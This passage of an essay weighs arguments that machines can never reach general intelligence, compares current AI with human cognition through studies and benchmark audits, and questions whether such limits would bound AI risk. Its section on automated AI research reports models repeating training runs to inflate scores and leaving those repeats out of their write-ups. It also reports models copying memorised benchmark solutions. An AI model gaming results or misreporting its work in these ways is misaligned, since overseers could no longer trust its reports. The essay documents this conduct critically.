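However, they ask for too much when they require anyone who calls AGI inevitable to prove that some tractable procedure will find it. People often have good reason to expect an engineering project to succeed before they can prove that it will. The engineers who trained the first successful networks on ImageNet could not have proved beforehand that training would work, and the worst-case theorems about training neural networks might have suggested that it would not. Whether machine learning can reproduce human abilities depends on the abilities and the methods, and engineers find out largely by trying.

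## Whether the brain is too complex to model

Even if machines could not learn human behaviour from examples, engineers might build a thinking machine another way. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith try to rule out every approach by arguing that nobody will ever have the mathematical model such a machine would need.

### The argument

They first made this case in a book in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition, keep the core argument, and they defended it again in a paper of October 2026. In outline:

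1. A complex system produces human intelligence, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can adequately model the whole behaviour of a complex system.
3. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running a mathematical model of it.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in the sense used here, exchanges energy with its surroundings and never reaches equilibrium. Its parts change and take on new functions, the boundary between the system and its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather, the economy and all living things are complex systems. A computer chip has billions of parts, which makes it complicated but not complex. Equations describe what it does, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a "logic system".

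Scientists model such systems only in part. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare AI's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces some of what the weather does. They also regard a language model as a partial model, one that captures mostly correct syntax. They rule out a model of everything the brain can do.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

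The formal part of the argument is about a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where the left-hand side is the average along one history up to time T, and E[X] is the average over all histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

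Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

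The table shows what happens to players who start with $100. The typical player is one who wins exactly half the rounds.

| Rounds | Average over all possible histories | Typical player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead, because it takes at least 56 wins to make a profit. A few extremely lucky players pull up the average. Someone who won 70 rounds, for example, would have about $47 million. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

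### From ergodicity to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training looks for a function f with a small average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. What engineers care about is the expected error on future cases. The error on the examples is a good guide to it only if the examples and the future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always come from a different distribution than the training data. In that case a small error in training guarantees nothing about later performance.

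This step conflates non-ergodicity with a shift between past and future data, but a process can be non-ergodic without any such shift. Suppose each person rolls a die once, writes the result on a card and reads the card aloud every morning. The process is non-ergodic because one person's average over time might be 2 and another's 5, while the average over everybody is 3.5. Yet the process doesn't change over time, and anyone who has heard a person's card once can predict every later reading.

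The gamble is also easy to model. The description above, with two factors and a fair coin, is a complete model, and the 14% comes from it. A program could learn this model from a single player's history by recording the factor in each round. It would soon find that only two factors occur, about equally often.

However, it matters what the program is trained to learn. A player's wealth cannot fall below about $0.60 in the first ten rounds, but by round 100 the typical player has $0.52. A network trained on the dollar amounts from the first ten rounds might handle this unfamiliar value badly, but one trained on the ratio of each amount to the previous one would encounter no new values. Much of the skill in building models lies in finding a description of the data that stays stable when others shift.

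Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection, warning that the simple example does not generalise and that real complex systems lack the recurring patterns that make the gamble manageable. If so, something other than non-ergodicity makes those systems impossible to model. The obvious candidate is that their rules keep changing unpredictably. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that human intelligence depends on such changes and that no learning system could keep up with them, which the definition of ergodicity does not help them do.

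They would also need to show that success is impossible, not only that it isn't guaranteed. A driver who moves from Germany to Britain has no guarantee that old habits will work there, but usually adapts within days. A machine can likewise keep learning after training, or use recent events as part of its input.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that after a few exchanges a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, and conclude that nobody could collect enough examples. But the number of cases matters only if they have too little in common for a learner to generalise. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a child can learn to multiply any of them from a rule and a few dozen examples.

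The 2026 paper makes a testable prediction that AI systems will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training data. Read literally, this was already false that October, when OpenAI's models solved hundreds of open mathematical questions whose solutions could not have been in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system, unlike a conversation or a playground full of children. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the prediction much narrower.

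### Equations that nobody can obtain

Landgrebe and Smith answer the argument from physics by saying that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for simulating a brain, because one would have to measure the quantum state of every particle in the brain and describe its surroundings. This answer does not depend on ergodicity.

They are surely right that nobody will measure a living brain in this way. Even much coarser models have proved difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the book, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them but still could not model the worm's behaviour when the review appeared.

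However, the measurements are needed only to copy a particular brain. Meteorologists cannot predict to the minute when a hurricane will reach land, because they cannot measure its state precisely enough, but they can still simulate storms that form, move and die out as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers building an AGI would need to make an intelligent system, not a copy of a particular one. The lack of measurements is a much more serious problem for people who hope to survive death by uploading their minds to a computer.

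Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would not help, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast its open surroundings. This is a strange objection, because each human brain also goes through only one history and cannot reliably forecast the world. If a simulated brain responded to new events just as the original would, it would be as intelligent as the original by any test of behaviour.

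### Whether new mathematics could help

Rapaport's main criticism is that the book shows only what people cannot do with existing methods, and this applies most directly to the premise about complex systems. The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but Landgrebe and Smith cite no law against modelling the brain comparable to the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion. They concede that mathematicians will invent new kinds of models, but argue that a sufficient advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, considered such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

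He also notices that the premise is close to being true by definition. The book describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. On this definition, it is trivial that engineers cannot model complex systems, but it is no longer obvious that intelligence requires one. The brain may be complex in this sense even if the abilities it supports are not. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system because drugs and partial brain damage impair thought. But a plane crashes if it loses a wing, and helicopters fly without wings. Similarly, these impairments are evidence about how human brains work, and do not show that every intelligent system must work the same way.

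Saba (2022) is more sympathetic in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review that shares the book's title. Saba, an AI researcher, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against general AI and is convinced that no known mathematics can describe the mind. One of his examples is self-driving cars, whose collective behaviour may change how traffic works once there are many of them, making earlier data a poor guide. But he adds that "never" is a very long time, and that someone may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

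Saba's other reservation is more damaging because it doesn't depend on new mathematics being developed. He points out that people can build systems they cannot model. For example, an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites its own instructions as it runs, but no general method can predict what such programs will do, since that would solve the halting problem.

This exposes an ambiguity in the claim that a computer needs a model. A computer needs exact instructions, but nobody has to know in advance what following them will lead to. The rules of Antihydra, the six-state machine described earlier, fit into three lines, yet nobody has proved whether it ever halts. Developers of language models cannot predict what a trained network will write either. So even if nobody could ever write equations that predict intelligent behaviour, someone might still be able to write a program that produces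 it.

Landgrebe and Smith would answer that engineering requires prediction, because engineers must know that a machine will meet its requirements. But engineers often establish this by testing. For example, they build cars with working brakes without an exact theory of the friction between a tyre and a road.

### Whether a partial model is enough

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy of the brain. They say that people cannot model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that copes with a new situation while looking for food. This fairly corrects critics who attribute that demand to them, but it makes their position look more like a report of present ignorance than a mathematical result.

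Rapaport argues that partial models may be better than complete ones. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that every model has to leave things out, and that anyone who took everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. Animals' senses also filter out most of what goes on around them. If people act on incomplete models, a machine's models do not have to be complete either. Researchers can find out only by measurement how much a model can leave out before the machine performs worse than a person.

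Rapaport also asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples of a complex process, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith replied that blood flows turbulently in the vessels that supply the brain, and that the brain's electric currents spread in ways that resemble turbulence. The point about blood is weak, because a computer has no neurons that need blood. The point about currents would matter if thought depended on their exact pattern, but people think fairly reliably even though neurons are noisy.

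Rapaport compares the book's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer sees some merit in the points about complexity but objects that the book rests very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions". It is an open question whether any mathematics could fully describe a complex system and how many of the brain's processes a machine would have to reproduce. The reviewer also considered the progress of language models evidence against the book, which treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI.

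### How brains manage it

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic events without any preparation. They grant that the brain has this ability, so they accept that a physical object does what they think no machine can do. They therefore need to explain why no artefact could do it too.

In their view, the brain cannot have an adequate model of its surroundings, because nobody can. If coping with the world means doing as well as someone who had such a model, people do not cope. Individuals rarely see a stock market crash coming, and the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. If coping means getting by with rough and often mistaken expectations, the lack of an adequate model does not prevent a computer from coping.

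One possible reason the brain might be too complex to model is that artefacts need designers who understand them, whereas evolution produced brains without understanding them. But training can also produce abilities that no designer understands. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody could ever supply a machine with training data for the practical skills that people use without being aware of how. Walking is such a skill, but a robot can generate its own data by trying to walk. Even *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), which also denies that algorithms can be generally intelligent, mentions that a four-legged robot can learn a fast and robust gait from the forces it senses from the ground.

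Another possible reason is that every machine is a logic system, and no logic system can do what a complex system does. Landgrebe and Smith say this even of devices that nobody has invented yet. But they also write that all of inanimate nature is complex, which would include computers. Nobody can model every atom in a chip, but engineers arrange the atoms so that most of these details do not affect the calculation. If complex matter can be organised to behave like a logic system, Landgrebe and Smith need an argument to show that people could never organise it to behave intelligently.

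Programs can also have many of the features that are supposed to set complex systems apart. While a neural network is training, its weights change constantly, small differences at the start can lead to different results, and training can get stuck in one region of possible weights, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply to examples like this that a program's output merely resembles some aspects of a complex system. But a close enough resemblance is sufficient when the question is what machines can do.

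### Uses that no list could contain

Roli and colleagues offer a more specific account of what organisms do and computers cannot. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
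2. An algorithm can find only those possibilities that its initial description of the world contains, at least implicitly.
3. So an algorithm cannot discover a truly new use for an object.
4. Organisms can, so their behaviour is not wholly algorithmic, and no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce from this that it would crack a coconut, because the first use depends only on its weight and the second on its hard, sharp corners. When people fix a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape, they combine several such properties without a plan.

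Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard, sharp and can be pushed to the left, but it would not know that only the hardness and sharpness matter. If the solution takes several steps, there may be no sign of progress along the way, so the robot could succeed only by luck. They concede that it could work out the answer if its program already stated that the block has sharp corners, that sharp corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable. In their view, this would not count as discovering anything new.

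Much depends here on what "implicitly" means. A robot with a fixed set of motors can carry out only finitely many sequences of movements in an hour, and one of them cracks the coconut on the engine block. In this sense, that use of the engine block was on a list before the robot started. If this means the robot's find is not a discovery, then human finds are not discoveries either, since a person's muscles also allow only a limited range of movements. And if new combinations of known facts do not count, it is unclear how much human improvisation would, because the person who fixed the ceiling already knew that corks plug holes and wax keeps out water.

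It is still difficult to pick out the few useful possibilities from an enormous number of useless ones, as in the search for long mathematical proofs. Roli and colleagues compare the search for a proof to stumbling through dark rooms, where each insight is like finding a light switch. They took this to show that mathematical discovery is not algorithmic. The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that.

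Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that learning systems find patterns nobody told them about. They reply that people still choose the data and the measure of success, so the system never chooses its own goal. The underlying problem, in their view, is that algorithms cannot want anything. They argue that some things are good or bad for an organism's survival because it constantly rebuilds and repairs itself, but nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so nothing is relevant to it. But choosing a goal is a different ability from finding new means to a goal. The imaginary robot already has the goal of opening the coconut, and its search would be the same if that goal had come from its own needs.

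They also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from its own history. A commenter in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights and the text it is working on are such a history. The objection is correct, since two models with different training can respond differently to the same input, but it does not show that either model cares about anything.

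### Jaeger's later work

Johannes Jaeger, one of the three, has since developed the point about relevance with Riedl and other colleagues in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They contrast the "small world" of an algorithm, where every problem is well defined, with the "large world" of an organism, where cues are scarce and ambiguous. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn a vague situation into a definite one by noticing what matters. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process, and that even bacteria can do it.

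They distinguish between simulating a process and claiming that the process is itself a computation. They say algorithms can mimic parts of what organisms do, so their conclusion is compatible with very capable AI.

In a July interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger goes further and says that models of living things are always incomplete, because an organism can do something the model left out. He compares this to Gödel's theorem, but the comparison is loose, because Gödel proved that every system of a certain kind has a gap, whereas Jaeger infers the gaps from how organisms behave. He applies this to the idea that surgeons could replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial devices. He argues that nobody could write down everything a neuron contributes, so nobody could be sure that a device replaced all of it.

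Jaeger still accepts that people might one day build something with real judgement, though he thinks it is far off and would need hardware that maintains and rebuilds itself. Roli and colleagues had already limited their conclusion to AI based on Turing machines and left open whether robots made from living cells could do better. Landgrebe and Smith allow no such exception, although they too hold that living things are wholly physical. A materialist can defend Jaeger's position more easily, because it attributes the difference between brains and present computers to how they are organised, which engineers might learn to change.

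## How closely current AI matches human cognition

Arguments about what machines can never do also have implications for current machines, and researchers have tested these implications extensively. The results for human-like behaviour look quite different from those for human-level performance.

### Centaur, a model of people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. It is one of the most ambitious attempts so far to build a human-like system.

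They first turned the records of 160 experiments into text. Each record contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and chose, in order. The collection covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, mostly in tasks about learning and decision-making. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better.

Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on general text. They added new weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones, and trained only these so that the model gave higher probabilities to the choices people had made. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

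For each experiment, they trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability p to the option a person chose, its score for that choice is −ln(p), so lower scores are better. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, and guessing evenly between two options always scores 0.69. The table shows average scores, with the corresponding probability in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Older cognitive models |
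|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none available |

The older models are mostly formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than these models in all but one of the experiments compared.

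The other rows cover experiments that were not in the training data. The task with a new story was about magic carpets, whereas Centaur had trained on a version about spaceships. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had excluded all logical reasoning from the training data. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

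The comparison with older models somewhat favors Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each older model one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur uses a person's earlier choices to predict the next one and can adjust to that person's habits. For the three-option task, they took the older model's parameters from a similar two-option experiment, which may be why that model did little better than guessing.

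In a case study by Binz and colleagues, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not. They then wrote a formula that combines the number of good ratings with the reliability of the experts who gave them. When fitted to each participant separately, the formula predicted choices as well as Centaur did. At least in this experiment, Centaur's advantage came from a regularity that psychologists had missed but could easily write down.

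Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment, because the model sees the person's real choices so far and its own errors don't build up. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur complete three kinds of experiment by itself. In a slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, where people differ in how far they plan ahead, Centaur reproduced the whole range of strategies instead of always acting like the average person.

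### Objections to Centaur

Critics soon found cases where Centaur does not behave like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. When they asked it for reaction times, it could produce times as short as one millisecond.

In one test, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the original instructions with an instruction always to output the same letter, which a human participant would have followed. Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions better than expected if it had followed the new one. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded.

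Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accepted that Centaur predicts choices well, but found that the behaviour it generates by itself differs systematically from people's. This is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of human participants.

Before Centaur existed, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made a more general objection to this kind of research in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They argued that researchers rely too much on how many human responses a neural network predicts. Controlled experiments, which change one feature of an image at a time, more often reveal differences between networks and people. They also pointed out that networks with very different designs predict human behaviour and brain activity about equally well, so good predictions are weak evidence that a network works the way a brain does.

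Centaur's developers accept part of this. Dirk Wulff, one of the developers, writes with Mata in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (2025) that "predictive success does not necessarily imply understanding". Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. They also acknowledge that their participants came mostly from rich Western countries and that text cannot represent every experiment. Marcel Binz said that other researchers still needed to validate the model, which the team had made freely available for this purpose (Whalen, *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*).

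These replies address the complaint that Centaur is not a theory, but not the 256-digit memory test. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words, which includes a memory test. Centaur probably fails to match people here because a transformer has direct access to all the text in its context window, so it has to learn from data to forget as people do. Training on more records of people forgetting might fix this failure, but the example shows that a model can predict millions of human choices and still lack an obvious human limitation.

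### Human errors and machine errors

Errors are a stricter test of human-likeness than correct answers, because many different methods lead to the same correct answer. Language models make some human errors without any special training. Many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is believable but does not follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, are worse at judging an argument when its logic conflicts with what they find plausible.

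Other errors differ sharply between people and AI. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People classified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. By 2023, however, a much larger network from Google went by shape 87% of the time, so this difference is not a permanent feature of neural networks.

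Better performance does not always make a network more human-like, as with the strongest chess programs. Bowers and colleagues mention that networks that are better at recognising objects tend to do worse on Brain-Score, a measure of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour.

### Unfamiliar games

A system trained on most of the internet may do well on a test because its training data included something similar. Tests of human-level ability are therefore more informative when the task is new.

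ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 99.9%. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The set-up may have greatly affected the score. According to a headline in R&D World, Astra scored 62.7% on an interactive reasoning benchmark, probably this one, and came close to a perfect score only with a custom adapter.

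People also improve with practice, but earlier language models hardly did. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* tests this with a board game that each model plays ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially, and they improved almost as much as people did.

These games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked highest on the group's general index of AI ability.

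### Inventing a new training method

Research is harder still, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could match SDPO, a recent human invention they had never seen. SDPO is a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next.

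On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time the figure was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave even a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. This is a rather human-like failing, since researchers sometimes do the same, but it means that somebody has to check everything the models report.

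Newer models did better, but they did not invent anything comparable. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably encountered SDPO in its training data and based its method on a partial copy. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 did not match the original paper's result even when Epoch AI gave it the text. The models therefore had difficulty both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

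*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies. In each, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

These experiments show a real weakness, but they compare AI with successful human research. People try many training methods that fail, and those rarely become well-known papers. Nobody has measured how many human researchers would have matched SDPO with the same budget. Achieving 15% of SDPO's gain is well below the best recent human work, but it may not be far below what a typical researcher would achieve.

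### What the audits of coding tests found

Doubts about the benchmarks make their results harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, which is then checked against tests the model has not seen. AI companies used the results as a standard measure of progress for about a year and a half.

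OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. Software engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers examined only problems that a good model had struggled with.

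Most of these flaws made models look worse than they were. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not include that name, so a programmer who fixed the fault perfectly but chose another name would have failed. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for three. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so part of the apparent slowdown in progress came from the test.

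But models could also score too well, because the problems and their solutions were public and were in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. The hidden tests for one of these required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

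OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of this benchmark's problems are also broken. Some of its tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken and the best model failed only about 20%, it must have passed some broken problems, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may reflect lenient tests or lucky guesses.

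According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. However, OpenAI had its own reason to criticise the test. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 80% on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 64.6%.

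### What Landgrebe and Smith infer

Landgrebe and Smith use the February audit to argue that high scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They also cite a study in which commercial models could guess an answer option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question. The hidden option was a wrong answer, so reasoning about the subject would not reveal it, but a model trained on the question might reproduce it.

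Their criticism of the tests is largely right, but they use the numbers selectively. They contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release and call the difference striking, though they allow that the newer problems are also harder. By the time their paper appeared in October 2026, OpenAI had reported the rise to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. That score has its own problems, but anyone who cites the early result as a sign of what models can't do should also mention the later one. They also hardly discuss that most of the flaws found in the February audit made models look less able.

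Landgrebe and Smith's deeper objection is that a fixed test samples a fixed distribution, so it cannot show how a model will perform when the world changes. This is true of any single test, but researchers can keep writing new tests after a model's training ends, and a model that does well on each of them has shown some ability to solve new problems. Landgrebe and Smith call writing new tests a partial remedy and acknowledge that models continue to improve on tests designed to resist contamination.

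They also concede that showing a test is flawed does not prove their thesis. The audits show only that certain tests cannot establish whether current models are approaching general intelligence.

### Whether the record fits the arguments

Current AI systems would fail at some things whether machines have a permanent limit or the technology is just unfinished. Checking which failures each argument predicts, and whether those failures last, is more informative than noting that failures exist.

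Lucas's formal argument implies nothing that these tests could check. The AI proofs of 2026 are already evidence against the looser idea that computers lack mathematical insight.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will turn out to be "decoys" under rigorous testing. Centaur's memory for digits fits this prediction well. But their theorem concerns doing even slightly better than chance, and Centaur does much better than chance in a wide range of experiments, including some unlike any in its training data. They could reply that psychology experiments are narrow tasks, which they accept AI may handle. Their argument would then need differences between people and machines that, unlike the preference for texture over shape, persist across broad behaviour as models and data grow.

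The results on unfamiliar games count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. AI's failures at research seem to support the prediction, but Landgrebe and Smith's theory does not explain those failures very well. A new training method runs on computers and has a definite score, so developing one is closer to what they call a logic system than to a conversation. Their theory gives no reason why this should be harder for AI than proving theorems. A more ordinary explanation is that a program can check a proof step quickly and with certainty, whereas a training experiment takes hours and its result is partly due to chance.

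None of these tests bears directly on Roli and colleagues' claim that an algorithm cannot discover a truly new use for an object. The designers of a video game decide in advance what every object can do. A better test would give a robot and a person the same leaking ceiling and the same box of odds and ends, none of them made for fixing leaks.

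## Whether such limits would bound the risks of advanced AI

People make two arguments that a real and permanent limit of this kind would bound the danger from AI. One is that hard problems would stop AI from becoming much more capable than people. The other is that a machine lacking part of human cognition could not do catastrophic harm, however capable it was in other ways.

### Naam's argument that self-improvement runs down

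I. J. Good, who criticised Lucas's argument, wrote in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

The writer Ramez Naam rejected the idea in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest and crudest methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. The work of designing minds might grow in the same way. In Naam's example, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as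 intelligent as itself.

The 70% figure comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But this calculation assumes that a designer with ability 1 produces a mind with ability 1, whereas the team in the example has ability 1 and has just produced a mind with ability 2. If the calculation is scaled to match the team's result, the AI's successor would have an ability of 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8, which is 41% better than the AI itself. According to the essay, an AI would also never have to accept a worse successor, because it could copy itself.

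Naam's second post starts from the more consistent assumption that a designer with ability 1, the level of the human team, can create a mind with ability 2. The table shows what follows if each AI has the same time and hardware to design the next one.

| Difficulty of designing a mind with ability N grows as | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Fifth AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | none |
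| N^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 18 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that the improvements usually die out, but they can do so far above human ability. Even the N² series ends with an AI four times as able as the entire team that started it. The essay points out that neither Good nor the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", needed growth to continue forever, so what matters is how far above human ability it stops.

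The figures in the table also assume fixed hardware. If the available design effort equals the AI's ability multiplied by its computing power, ten times as much computing power raises the N² ceiling from 4 to 40 and the N³ ceiling from 2.8 to 8.9.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the question may not have a single answer. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the same progress can look exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on another, for example if one measure is the logarithm of the other. "Twice as intelligent" therefore means little until somebody chooses a scale. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several uncertain quantities.

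### From hard problems to small consequences

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the more general argument behind posts like Naam's in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or in similarly difficult classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
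4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

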